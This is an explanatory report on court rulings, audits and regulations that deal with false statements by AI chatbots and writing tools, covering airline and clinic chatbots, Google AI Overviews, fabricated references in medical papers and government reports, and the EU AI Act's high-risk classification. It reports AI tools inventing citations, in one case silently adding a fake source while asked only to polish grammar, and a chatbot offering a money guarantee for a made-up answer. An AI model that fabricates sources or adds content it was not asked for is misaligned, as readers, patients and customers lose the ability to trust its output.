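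After the complaint, Aesthetify instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the German word for a medical specialist, and added a filter that blocked the word in replies. The judges rejected the company's argument that the chatbot acted autonomously, taking the easy fix as evidence that the company had controlled it all along. They banned the false claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable violation, and ordered the company to pay €260 in warning costs. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

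DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that the Hamm and Air Canada decisions, taken together, may show courts in effect holding companies strictly liable (liable without proof of carelessness) for what chatbots on their own websites tell people. This is formally wrong about the Air Canada case, in which Rivers found negligence. But he had no evidence about how the airline had built or tested the chatbot, so he seems to have inferred carelessness mainly from the wrong answer. As of June, DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision. A California law passed in 2025, AB 316, already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm".

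### "Users can check"

Aesthetify also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' correct profiles on its website. Google made a similar argument about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with its search results. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) answered it at length on 28 May.

In January 2026, two Munich publishers found that a Google search for their online shop's name plus the German word for "scam" produced a summary that began "Yes" and accused them of dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete suggested that search. The software had confused the publishers with other companies, and the first source it cited did not mention them. They complained on 2 February, and a similar summary appeared on 10 February.

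Google argued that users can follow the links and that they know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that both points might be true, but held that being able to disprove a statement does not generally free its maker from liability. It compared the summaries to newspaper front pages, since publishers are liable for a headline that makes sense on its own even if the article inside corrects it. An AI Overview also makes sense on its own, and the ones in this case had no warning that they might be unreliable, so readers had little reason to check them. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to open every link to be safe. Rivers had similarly asked why Air Canada's customers should double-check its website.

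Checking the linked sources would often have failed to confirm a correct answer anyway. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the AI startup Oumi, which found that 91% of AI Overviews were correct but that the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct ones. On those figures, about 40% of all answers were both correct and supported by their links. A user who finds no support for an answer therefore can't conclude that it is false.

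The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because they were in the software's own words and included claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. It banned most of the accusations. According to the German text of the judgment, LG München I (2026), liability under the provision the court applied does not depend on fault, so a company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. Google told The Decoder that the ruling was not yet final and that "people can dig deeper and verify". By mid-June Google was set to appeal, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*.

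Two other rulings from 2026 favored the companies. On 1 June a Berlin court held that Google was not itself using a perfume maker's trademarks when its AI Overviews recommended cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. The summaries largely kept to the search results and linked each statement to one of them. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) finds the two German decisions compatible, since the further a summary departs from its sources, the more likely courts are to treat it as the company's own statement.

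In January, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim based on a much more explicit promise than Air Canada's. A chatbot described a university campus that did not exist and, when the user objected, offered 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong. The user sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The court held that an AI system cannot make legally recognized expressions of intent, City News Service reports. It also held that the developer would be liable only if the user proved fault and concrete damage, according to CADE Project's *Chinese court rules AI developer not automatically liable for hallucination errors*. Neither side appealed, and the judgment is final, Gowling WLG notes.

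The Hangzhou and Air Canada decisions differ in their facts as well as their legal systems. Moffatt asked an airline about its own refund rule, which it could be expected to know, and spent money because of the answer. The user in Hangzhou had much less reason to believe that a software developer would pay 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer about a university.

### The sum over a million conversations

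Moffatt cost Air Canada $812.02 and some staff time, and a company can budget for losses of that size. Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations a year and misstates a term in 1 of every 1,000. If 1 in 10 of those misstatements leads to an $800 claim that the company has to pay, the 100 claims cost $80,000 a year. An automatic check at 20 cents per conversation would cost $200,000 a year and, even if it caught 90% of the errors, would save only $72,000. The company would therefore lose less money by skipping the check and paying the claims.

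Its customers would not agree to this. A thousand of them got a wrong answer, and only a hundred got any money. Many of the other 900 will have lost nothing because they never acted on the answer, but some will have lost $800 and given up trying to recover it. Moffatt had to exchange emails with the airline for months and then wait for a tribunal, which ruled 15 months after the flights. If 400 customers give up, they lose $320,000 that never appears in the company's accounts. The errors then cost the company and its customers a total of $400,000 a year, and a $200,000 check would prevent $360,000 of that. Each of these customers also has to bear the whole $800 alone, whereas the company can spread its losses over a million conversations.

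The company may still be making a mistake by its own figures. If 5% of conversations are about refunds and prices, and those conversations contain all the costly errors, checking only them would cost $10,000 and save $72,000, provided the company could reliably identify them.

The $80,000 estimate also assumes that each customer's answer is right or wrong independently of the others. Suppose instead that customers ask about 50 terms, with 20,000 conversations a year on each, and that the chatbot gives everyone who asks about a term the same answer. Each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong in a given year. The average cost is still $80,000 a year. But in about 95% of years nothing goes wrong, and in the rest at least 20,000 people get the same false answer, leading to at least 2,000 claims and $1.6 million in costs. The company could go several years without a complaint and still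 learn very little about this risk.

The share of customers who claim could also rise above 1 in 10 once they hear from one another. A single email from Cursor's bot was enough to spread a false rule to everyone who read the Reddit thread. The company lost subscriptions, which a budget for refund claims would not include.

But repeated errors are much easier to find than scattered ones. In an afternoon, an employee can ask a chatbot 50 questions and compare its answers with the company's policies, although a chatbot that words its answers differently each time must be asked each question several times. At Air Canada, anyone who followed the link in the chatbot's answer could have seen that the linked page contradicted it.

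## Invented references in medical papers and health policy

An invented reference in a medical paper can go unnoticed for years if nobody tries to read the cited study, and the patients who might suffer from the error will probably never see the paper. By contrast, a customer who relies on a chatbot's incorrect refund rule finds out when the refund doesn't come.

Maxim Topaz leads a team developing AI for health care at Columbia University's School of Nursing. When he used an AI tool to polish a paper's grammar and formatting, it silently added a source that did not exist, as Bove (2026) reports in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*. The fake passed several layers of peer review before an editor caught it, according to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*. "I know about hallucinations," Topaz told Bove, but that knowledge didn't help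 much because someone who asks for polishing has little reason to look for new references.

### The Lancet audit

Topaz and four colleagues then searched other people's papers for fabricated references and published the results in The Lancet in May 2026. They covered 2.5 million papers that appeared between January 2023 and 18 February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The papers contained 125.6 million references, and the researchers could verify 97.1 million of them using identifiers such as a PubMed number.

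The hard part was telling an invented study from a real one with a mistake in its details. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* and Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* describe the procedure:

1. Software looked up each identifier and compared the official record with the reference as the paper gave it.
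2. Where the two differed, a series of filters removed false alarms. AI helped to recognize harmless differences, such as an informally shortened title.
3. The software searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A title found in none of them counted as a fabrication, and a real title with the wrong identifier counted as a reference error.

The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

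| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The share of affected papers rose about tenfold. The "12-fold" increase in much of the press coverage refers to the rate of fabricated references, which rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. Most of the affected papers (91%) had one or two fabricated references. One paper on urinary surgery had 18 out of 30, and all 18 matched the paper's narrow topic and were credited to real urologists.

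Of the references the system called fabricated, 91% really were. If that rate holds for the final list, about 360 of its 4,046 references are real. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that the researchers did not estimate how many fabrications the system missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the short letter left out considerable detail about the methods.

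Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*. That leaves about 45 papers on which they had acted, but Topaz told CBS News that none of the mistakes had led to a correction or retraction. Both statements can be true only if those 45 papers received something milder, such as a published expression of concern. Many of the affected papers were recent, so some corrections may have come later.

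Editors and researchers disagree about what should happen to these papers. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of major medical journals, argued in a commentary that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, since authors are responsible for the whole paper. Topaz would retract a paper if the fake references are central to its conclusions, and correct it if one or two are incidental. His position seems more proportionate, but someone has to read each paper and decide what the fake references were for. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the audit "simplistic" because it did not distinguish central references from incidental ones.

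Finding invented references still depends partly on readers who look them up. In March, Retraction Watch (2026) reported that a hospital librarian in England had checked every reference in a Springer Nature article and found that 12 of the 14 did not exist. The author said the list was a mistake and sent a replacement, which contained more nonexistent sources.

### Why another count is far higher

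In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated that 146,932 hallucinated citations entered PubMed Central and three archives of preprints (papers posted before peer review) in 2025. They estimated 8,140 in PubMed Central for August 2025, twice what the Lancet audit found there in more than three years.

The two studies count different things. Zhao and colleagues estimated an overall rate of invented references rather than trying to prove that particular ones were fake. They searched for titles in large databases, set aside those that did not look like academic works, and tracked the share that remained unmatched. Some titles had always failed to match because of formatting problems or gaps in the databases. That share was fairly stable until late 2022, so the researchers treated it as the normal error rate and attributed the later excess to language models.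 In PubMed Central, the excess reached 0.27% of references by August 2025, or 270 in 100,000. That is roughly 20 times the Lancet audit's rate at the end of that year, which works out to about 13 in 100,000, assuming the average paper had about 39 verifiable references.

Much of it probably comes from the 28.5 million references that the Lancet audit left out, almost a quarter of the total. A made-up study has no real identifier, so the audit could catch it only if the reference carried another paper's identifier. One commenter on Retraction Watch suggests that publishers' software often adds these wrong identifiers afterwards, through loose matching. If so, the audit caught only the fakes that happened to receive one. The same commenter found nine apparent fabrications in a materials science paper outside the audit's scope, one of them credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

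Zhao and colleagues' method would count too many fakes if authors had begun citing more real work that the databases don't list. It would also miss some fakes that have spread, because the researchers accepted a title as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing it. Their figure for PubMed Central rests on a 10% sample of its papers, and their total for 2025 assumes that the trend up to August continued. The audit is better evidence that particular references are fake, but its count of 4,046 is best treated as close to a minimum.

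Neither study shows that a language model wrote any particular reference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) lists paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) and deliberate manipulation as other possible causes. The audit found signs of paper mills, including 11 papers in one surgical journal with the same two core authors and 15 fabricated references.

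Both studies date the steepest rise from mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Zhao and colleagues explain the delay better than the Lancet audit does. They point out that AI search tools and research assistants that collect citations automatically came later than chatbots. The Lancet audit cites the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper, which would explain a delay only until June 2023. Zhao and colleagues also found more hallucinated citations in research fields with more signs of AI writing. Language models are therefore very likely the main cause of the rise, even if a paper mill or a careless author is responsible for a given case.

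Peer review removed few of the suspect references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of those references were still there. Most journals were affected, including many with relatively high impact.

### The MAHA report

On 22 May 2025 the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) Commission published a report on chronic disease in children. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said it used "gold-standard" science. The report cited more than 500 studies and other sources. A week later, NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* reported that seven of them did not appear to exist.

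NOTUS described in detail four of the fake citations in the MAHA report. Tuquero (2025), in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, compared the report's original text with the corrected version.

| Invented study | Claim in the original report | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Adolescent mental health during COVID-19, credited to Katherine Keyes | 20–25% of adolescents reported anxiety symptoms and 15–20% depressive symptoms | Cites a real report with figures of 21% and 17% |
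| Two studies of drug advertising to consumers | Antidepressant advertising led to inappropriate requests from parents | Says advertising "is believed to" encourage use, citing a 2006 study of data from 1994 to 2001 |
| Steroid tablets for childhood asthma, credited to Harold Farber | Doctors overprescribe in 25–40% of mild cases | Drops the figures but keeps the claim that overprescription occurs |

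Keyes and Farber both said they had not written the papers credited to them. Tuquero breaks down the seven differently, counting four papers that do not exist and three real ones whose findings the report misdescribed.

White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt blamed "formatting issues". A health department spokesperson called the errors minor and said that "the substance of the MAHA report remains the same". But a formatting error does not explain a citation to a study that its supposed author never wrote. Some of the substance also changed, since the asthma figures disappeared. The anxiety figures were about right, though, which shows that a claim can be true even when its reference is false.

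Nobody has established publicly how the invented studies got into the report. Some of the report's web links contained "oaicite", a piece of text that users have found in ChatGPT's output, according to a Washington Post article that Tuquero cites. This is good evidence that someone used ChatGPT for some of the references, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT supplied the nonexistent ones or wrote any of the report's text. When asked whether the government had used AI, Leavitt referred the question to the health department, which did not answer Tuquero's inquiry.

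Checking only whether the studies exist would have missed other errors. The report cited a real review as showing that therapy works at least as well as psychiatric medicine. Joanne McKenzie, a statistician on the review, told NOTUS that it did not cover therapy.

### Deloitte's staffing plan for Newfoundland and Labrador

The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to deal with its shortage of doctors and nurses. The health department published the 526-page document in May 2025. That November, The Independent's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* identified at least four citations to research papers that did not seem to exist.

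One citation supported the claim that bonuses for recruiting and keeping staff cost less than hiring and training new employees. Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor whom Deloitte listed as an author, said her team had never done such a cost study or had the financial data for one. Another citation supported the claim that local recruitment is usually the most cost-effective strategy. A third supported the statement that respiratory therapists had more work and stress during the pandemic, which hardly anyone would dispute. All three papers seem to be fictitious, but an error in the first two could cost the province far more because a health department could base spending on their claims.

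Deloitte said that AI "was not used to write the report" but was selectively used "to support a small number of research citations", according to The Independent's *Deloitte breaks silence on N.L. healthcare report*. The firm apparently meant this to reassure people and seemed to treat finding references as a safer task for AI than writing, but it is one of the riskier tasks for a model working from memory. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models for missing references without allowing web search in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, and the five models released in 2026 invented 35% of them.

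Deloitte also said that it stood by its recommendations and that correcting the citations would not affect the findings. If so, the recommendations were never based on the four studies, and readers of the C$1.6 million plan would want to know the actual basis. A month earlier, the firm had agreed to refund part of its fee for an Australian government report with similar errors. Brake (2026) reports that the Canadian province's accounting regulator cannot investigate Deloitte Inc., the legal entity that produced the health plan.

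### From a reference to a treatment

Medical studies cite earlier studies, reviews summarize them, guideline committees turn the reviews into recommendations, and doctors follow the guidelines. Topaz fears that an invented study will pass through all of these steps, but researchers have documented this for only some of them.

| Step | Evidence for invented references |
|---|---|
| An AI tool invents a reference and the author keeps it | Documented |
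| A journal publishes it | Documented |
| Later papers and reviews repeat it | Reported by the Lancet audit's team, without naming the reviews |
| A guideline relies on it | Feared, with a documented parallel in retracted studies |
| A doctor chooses a different treatment because of it | Feared |

Columbia Nursing quotes Topaz as saying that other papers, including systematic reviews, already cite some of the fake studies from the urinary surgery paper. A systematic review collects all the studies on a question and extracts their results. Its writers should notice a fake when they try to extract its results, because there is no paper to open. An invented study is more likely to enter as background, when someone copies a claim together with its reference. Fakes can enter ordinary review articles more easily, because these often summarize a field without extracting data. In the audit, review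 articles contained 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, compared with 10.6 for other types.

Clinical guidelines sometimes cite retracted papers, a problem similar to citing invented ones. In *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer compared 20,553 guidelines with a list of retracted papers and found 107 that cited work retracted more than five years earlier. They also checked 42 citations to retracted work by hand. Only two expressed any doubt about the work, and none mentioned the retraction. Guideline writers sometimes miss serious problems, then, even when a public notice exists. They may catch invented studies more often, because an invented paper, unlike a retracted one, won't open when someone clicks on it.

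Some public statements go further than this evidence. Topaz told CBS News that fake references "will end up in those guidelines", and the Columbia press release quotes him as saying that the discovery "directly impacts patients". His co-author Laura-Maria Peltonen was more careful, saying in the University of Eastern Finland's announcement of the audit that errors can reach patient care if fabricated references enter the evidence base. In these statements, neither researcher identifies a patient whose treatment changed.

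A doctor who asks a chatbot for evidence at the bedside bypasses journals, reviews and guidelines. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested this use in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with severe brain and nerve conditions. It found that 27% of the references from a GPT model and 50% of those from Grok were fabricated, including references to randomized trials that never took place. These figures don't show how many doctors act on such answers without looking up the trial.

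Errors in AI transcription can also reach patient care in a few steps. If software that turns a consultation into notes adds a symptom the patient never mentioned, the next doctor may treat it as part of the patient's history. Outsiders can't measure such errors the way they measure fake references, because no public index lists what patients said. The only check may be a recording or the memory of someone who was in the room. Zhao and colleagues expect false content to be more common in clinical documentation than in science, harder to detect and less likely to be corrected. This is plausible, but they did not measure clinical notes. The amount of AI-generated clinical text is probably large. Bove cites an American Medical Association report in which over 80% of physicians said they use AI in their work, for tasks such as summarizing research and preparing clinical documentation.

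### Why a reference list looks like clerical work

Topaz told CBS News that fake citations get in when an author writes a statement and then asks AI for a source. The author already believes the statement, so adding the reference feels like finishing the formatting. Medical editors were also used to mistakes in reference lists long before ChatGPT. According to CIDRAP, systematic reviews have found errors in about one in four references in medical articles. An editor who can't find a cited study therefore has good reason to suspect a typing error, and an author can plausibly blame an invented reference on "formatting issues".

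Authors also have little incentive to check their references. Suppose, for illustration, that an author takes 40 references from an AI tool, with a 10% chance that at least one is invented, and that a correction or retraction would cost the author $5,000 in time and reputation. If publishers act on 1.6% of affected papers, as in the audit, the author's expected loss is 10% × 1.6% × $5,000, or $8. Neither checking by hand nor checking automatically is worth it to the author. Checking all 40 by hand at $5 each costs $200, and an automatic check at 20 cents each costs $8 but saves only $7.20 if it cuts the expected loss by 90%.

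That calculation leaves out harm to patients, which might come years later, in another country, through a guideline that the author had no part in writing. The author would not have to pay for that harm or learn that the reference was false, and might use the same tool with more confidence for the next paper. Medical papers have no equivalent of the opposing side in court, which has a reason to look up every case and often does so within days. In ThePrint's *1 in every 277 biomedical papers worldwide has a fake citation* (2026), Topaz says it is unreasonable to expect peer reviewers to verify every reference, and wants publishers to run automatic checks before review begins. If a journal checked every list and acted on every fake, the expected loss in the example would rise to $500, and even the $200 check by hand would be worth paying for.

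In *Citation integrity in the AI era*, Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026) propose checking whether each cited study exists, whether its details are right, and whether it supports the claim. Software can do much of the first two checks, but the third needs a person who knows the subject. For digestive and liver medicine, they suggest prioritizing citations that bear on decisions such as how often to screen patients, who should get a transplant and which cancer treatment to choose. Nobody has yet tested how well this workflow performs or how much labor it takes. An editor also can't set those priorities from the reference list alone, because it doesn't show whether a study justifies a transplant rule or supports a sentence of background.

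## How organizations classify AI uses before deployment

An organization that classifies its AI uses before deployment estimates the loss from a false output (L in the checking rule) once for each use, then applies the same safeguards to every output for that use.

Organizations classify AI uses in three main ways. Some follow a regulator's list of uses that need strict safeguards, as in the EU. A list is quick to apply but misses any use the regulator left out. Others, such as Canada's federal government, use a questionnaire that assigns points for features such as how many people a system affects, then convert the total into a level. A questionnaire can handle new uses, but the people filling it in often want the project to go ahead. Companies can also define their own tiers with rules for each, such as unrestricted use for internal drafts and a second reader for anything a client will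 see. These tiers can fit the business closely, but outsiders rarely get to see them.

### The EU's list

The EU AI Act bans a few AI practices, imposes most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for some others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and meet accuracy standards. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

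Article 6 decides which systems are high-risk. European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain how to apply it:

1. Check whether the system is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, which cover medical devices, machinery and toys among other things. If so, and if the product needs a third-party conformity assessment (an outside check before sale), the system is high-risk.
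2. Otherwise, compare its intended purpose with the uses in Annex III. They fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.
3. If the purpose matches a listed use, ask whether the system profiles people, for example by predicting how someone will perform at work. If it does, it is always high-risk.
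4. If it doesn't, see whether one of the four exemptions in Article 6(3) applies.

The Commission reads the first step broadly. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) points out that a product can meet the assessment condition even if its maker does all the checking internally, as long as the maker has to apply harmonised standards. The second step requires the system to match one of the specific listed uses, not just work in a listed area. The list of uses is exhaustive until the Commission formally amends it.

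The European Commission treats human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, so a provider can't show that a system is low-risk by adding a human reviewer.

### The four exemptions

A listed system escapes the high-risk class if it does one of four things:

- **A narrow procedural task**, such as sorting school applications by grade level. Ranking them as more or less useful would go too far.
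- **Improving finished human work**, such as polishing the style of a judgment that a judge has already written.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions**, such as inconsistent grading by a teacher, provided it does not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review.
- **Preparing for an assessment**, such as giving an official who decides on public benefits references to the relevant legal provisions.

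The second and fourth exemptions cover tasks in which AI systems have made things up. Maxim Topaz asked a tool only to polish his paper, and it added a source that did not exist. The problem may be worse with references to legal provisions, since one current model in the Thai test invented about one statute section in seven. An official who relies on an invented provision could wrongly refuse someone's benefits, even though the system never evaluated the case.

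The draft has no separate test of harm to catch this. If a system meets one condition, its provider may treat it as exempt "despite the fact that certain risks might remain", in the European Commission's words. Providers must still read the conditions narrowly, and the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision. They can't avoid the rules by splitting one system into several harmless-looking parts, because the Commission assesses the combination. But providers make the assessment themselves, then must document it and register the system in an EU database.

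### The delay and the status of the guidelines

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. Those for Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the AI Omnibus. The European Parliament voted for it on 16 June, and the Council gave its final approval later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards were late. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

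The guidelines still appear to be a draft in early December 2026. The Commission took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of the year, but SRD Rechtsanwälte notes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that there is no formal timetable. Even the final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

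### Who sets the purpose of a general-purpose assistant

Under the EU AI Act, the provider sets a system's intended purpose through its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. That purpose is easy to identify for software that only scores loan applicants, but much harder for an assistant that will write a poem, summarize a contract or rank job candidates on request.

Under the draft, if a provider presents an assistant as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the assistant's purpose and classify it as high-risk. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. The law firm Wilson Sonsini adds that foreseeable misuse does not by itself count as an intended purpose. Ranking job candidates with a chatbot may therefore be misuse of one product and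 an intended use of another, depending on how clearly each provider ruled it out.

The EU AI Act's definition of intended purpose refers to the provider, which does not fit the view in DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) that the user of a tool such as Copilot or ChatGPT defines its intended purpose. But if a deployer changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk to a high-risk one, Article 25 gives that deployer the duties of a provider.

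These rules classify a system by what people may do with it, and the class can have little to do with a particular document. A law firm's general assistant might count as high-risk because its provider never ruled out using it to rank job candidates, which has no bearing on whether the citations in the firm's next brief exist.

### A law firm's research assistant

Suppose a provider sells lawyers a tool that finds and summarizes case law. It is not a safety component, so only Annex III could make it high-risk. The nearest entry covers systems "intended to be used by a judicial authority or on their behalf" to help that authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts (reproduced in SpringLex, 2024). It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

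The European Commission places lawyers' tools outside this entry because lawyers act for their clients, not the court. The research assistant is therefore not high-risk unless its provider markets it for a listed use. If a partner starts using it while sitting as an arbitrator, the firm may have changed the tool's purpose and taken on a provider's duties.

A tool that reads the facts of a case and suggests precedents to a judge is high-risk, and none of the exemptions applies. The entry lists research "and" application, but the Commission considers either one sufficient. The entry protects the judge's own reasoning, but a fabricated precedent can also reach the judge through a party's filing, as apparently happened in the Georgia case.

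Some tools that courts themselves use fall outside the entry too. The European Commission's examples include:

- software that transcribes hearings for the case file, even though "inaccuracies may affect fundamental rights"
- a chatbot on a court's website that tells visitors about deadlines and available remedies
- a search tool that summarizes published decisions for the public and court staff, which is exempt as a narrow procedural task.

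Someone who misses an appeal deadline because the court's chatbot gave the wrong date could lose the case. The draft's treatment of the search tool is also hard to reconcile with another passage, which says a system that identifies the relevant legal aspects and summarizes the text is likely to be high-risk. The difference seems to be whether the tool works from the facts of a pending case.

### An airline chatbot and a health report

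The airline chatbot is not high-risk, because Annex III's entry on essential services covers public benefits, creditworthiness, life and health insurance, and emergency calls, but not fares or refunds. It only has to comply with Article 50, which requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system. Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the EU did not postpone this duty, which took effect on 2 August 2026. A customer in Jake Moffatt's position would learn that software had answered the question about bereavement fares, but not that the answer was wrong.

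Whether the EU AI Act classes a tool for writing health reports as high-risk depends on the kind of report. A tool that helps consultants write a staffing plan, like the one Deloitte produced for Newfoundland and Labrador, matches nothing in the two annexes used to identify high-risk systems. Article 50 requires a label on AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Deloitte put its name on its plan, which still cited invented studies.

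A tool that drafts reports on individual patients may be a medical device. If its provider intends it to support diagnosis or treatment, EU medical device law may require an outside assessment, which would make the tool high-risk under Annex I. If it only turns dictation into tidy notes, the provider can argue that it is not a medical device. Annex III lists emergency patient triage but not clinical notes. An invented symptom could mislead the next doctor however the tool is classified.

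| Use | Class under the Act | Main duty that bears on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant for a law firm | Not high-risk | None specific |
| Precedent tool for judges | High-risk | Accuracy and human oversight, from December 2027 |
| Airline chatbot | Not high-risk | Tell customers it is AI |
| Tool for a health staffing plan | Not high-risk | Label AI text, unless a person reviews it and takes responsibility |
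| Patient reports, if the tool is a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk | Accuracy and human oversight, from August 2028 |

### The United States, Canada, NIST and the providers

Other schemes start from different questions, but most also approach false statements indirectly.

| Scheme | What leads to stricter treatment | What it requires about false statements |
|---|---|---|
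| US federal "high-impact" test | The output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety | Testing before use and monitoring afterwards, with no separate question about invented facts |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | A high score on a questionnaire about an automated decision | Checks on the quality of the data going in |
| NIST's mapping step | No fixed threshold | A record of the system's limits and the cost of its errors |
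| Providers' usage policies | Use in areas such as law or medicine | Review by a qualified person |

The US test comes from memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office sent to federal agencies in April 2025. Agencies must assess the impact of high-impact AI, train the people who operate it, and give those affected a way to appeal. The words "principal basis" exclude many writing tasks. For example, the output of a tool that finds references for a government report is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone. So even if AI supplied the MAHA report's invented studies, that use would probably not have counted as high-impact under the memorandum.

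Canada's assessment is compulsory for federal departments that use automated systems to make administrative decisions about people, or to help make them. It asks 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it. The risk answers produce a score as a percentage of the maximum, which puts the system in one of four levels:

- Level I: up to 25%
- Level II: 26–50%
- Level III: 51–75%
- Level IV: above 75%.

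At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. A department that scores at least 80% on the second set of questions gets a 15% reduction in its risk score. A system at 55% would then drop from Level III to Level II and no longer need a human to decide, although a wrong decision would harm the person affected just as much. The reduction makes sense if the measures prevent errors, but the questionnaire records only that a department has adopted them, not how many errors they catch (d in the checking rule). A system that only answers questions about a benefit may not need an assessment, since it doesn't decide who receives the benefit.

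NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework comes closest to the checking rule. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. In the mapping step, an organization describes what the system is for, who will use its output, the limits of its knowledge, and the harm its errors could cause. The organization also estimates how likely each impact is and how large it would be, which amounts to estimating q and L. NIST's 2024 guidance on generative AI adds confabulation, its term for confidently stated falsehoods, to the risks to consider. An organization that followed these steps carefully would probably notice that a refund chatbot can mislead customers. But NIST sets no level at which a check becomes necessary, so an organization can identify the problem and decide to do nothing.

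Usage policies are private rules that customers accept when they use a provider's models. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified professional to review advice in areas such as law and healthcare before it reaches the public, and makes the customer responsible for its accuracy. A September 2025 revision limited this requirement to consumer-facing uses, which seems to exclude a law firm's internal research. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. Steven Schwartz was a lawyer, so the *Mata* filing would have passed a test that required only a licensed professional's involvement. Neither rule is likely to cover an airline's answer about refunds, since it is not legal or medical advice.

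### Do deployers treat the classes as a general measure of stakes?

It is unfair to fault these schemes for missing false statements if they weren't designed to catch them. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, describes high-risk uses as those that can pose serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The draft guidelines add that the list is short to spare most systems an unnecessary burden. A misstated refund rule can cost someone several hundred dollars, but it doesn't justify the paperwork required for software that decides who gets a mortgage. On this view, the AI Act leaves such errors to existing laws that suit them better. Moffatt recovered the money through a claim of negligent misrepresentation, and courts punish lawyers for fabricated citations under duties that long predate AI.

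Deployers would be making a mistake if they took "not high-risk" to mean "low stakes". A compliance team has to classify each system under the Act anyway, and would find it convenient to use the result to decide which outputs need checking. The law firm's research assistant and the airline's chatbot would then get the lightest safeguards.

There is little evidence that deployers drop checks because the Act doesn't require them. Lewis Silkin tells businesses to begin by mapping their AI systems against the Act's criteria, and DLA Piper reports that organizations regularly ask whether multi-purpose tools are automatically high-risk. This shows that the Act's classes are a common starting point, at least among clients of firms that sell advice on it, but not that any company has dropped a check as a result.

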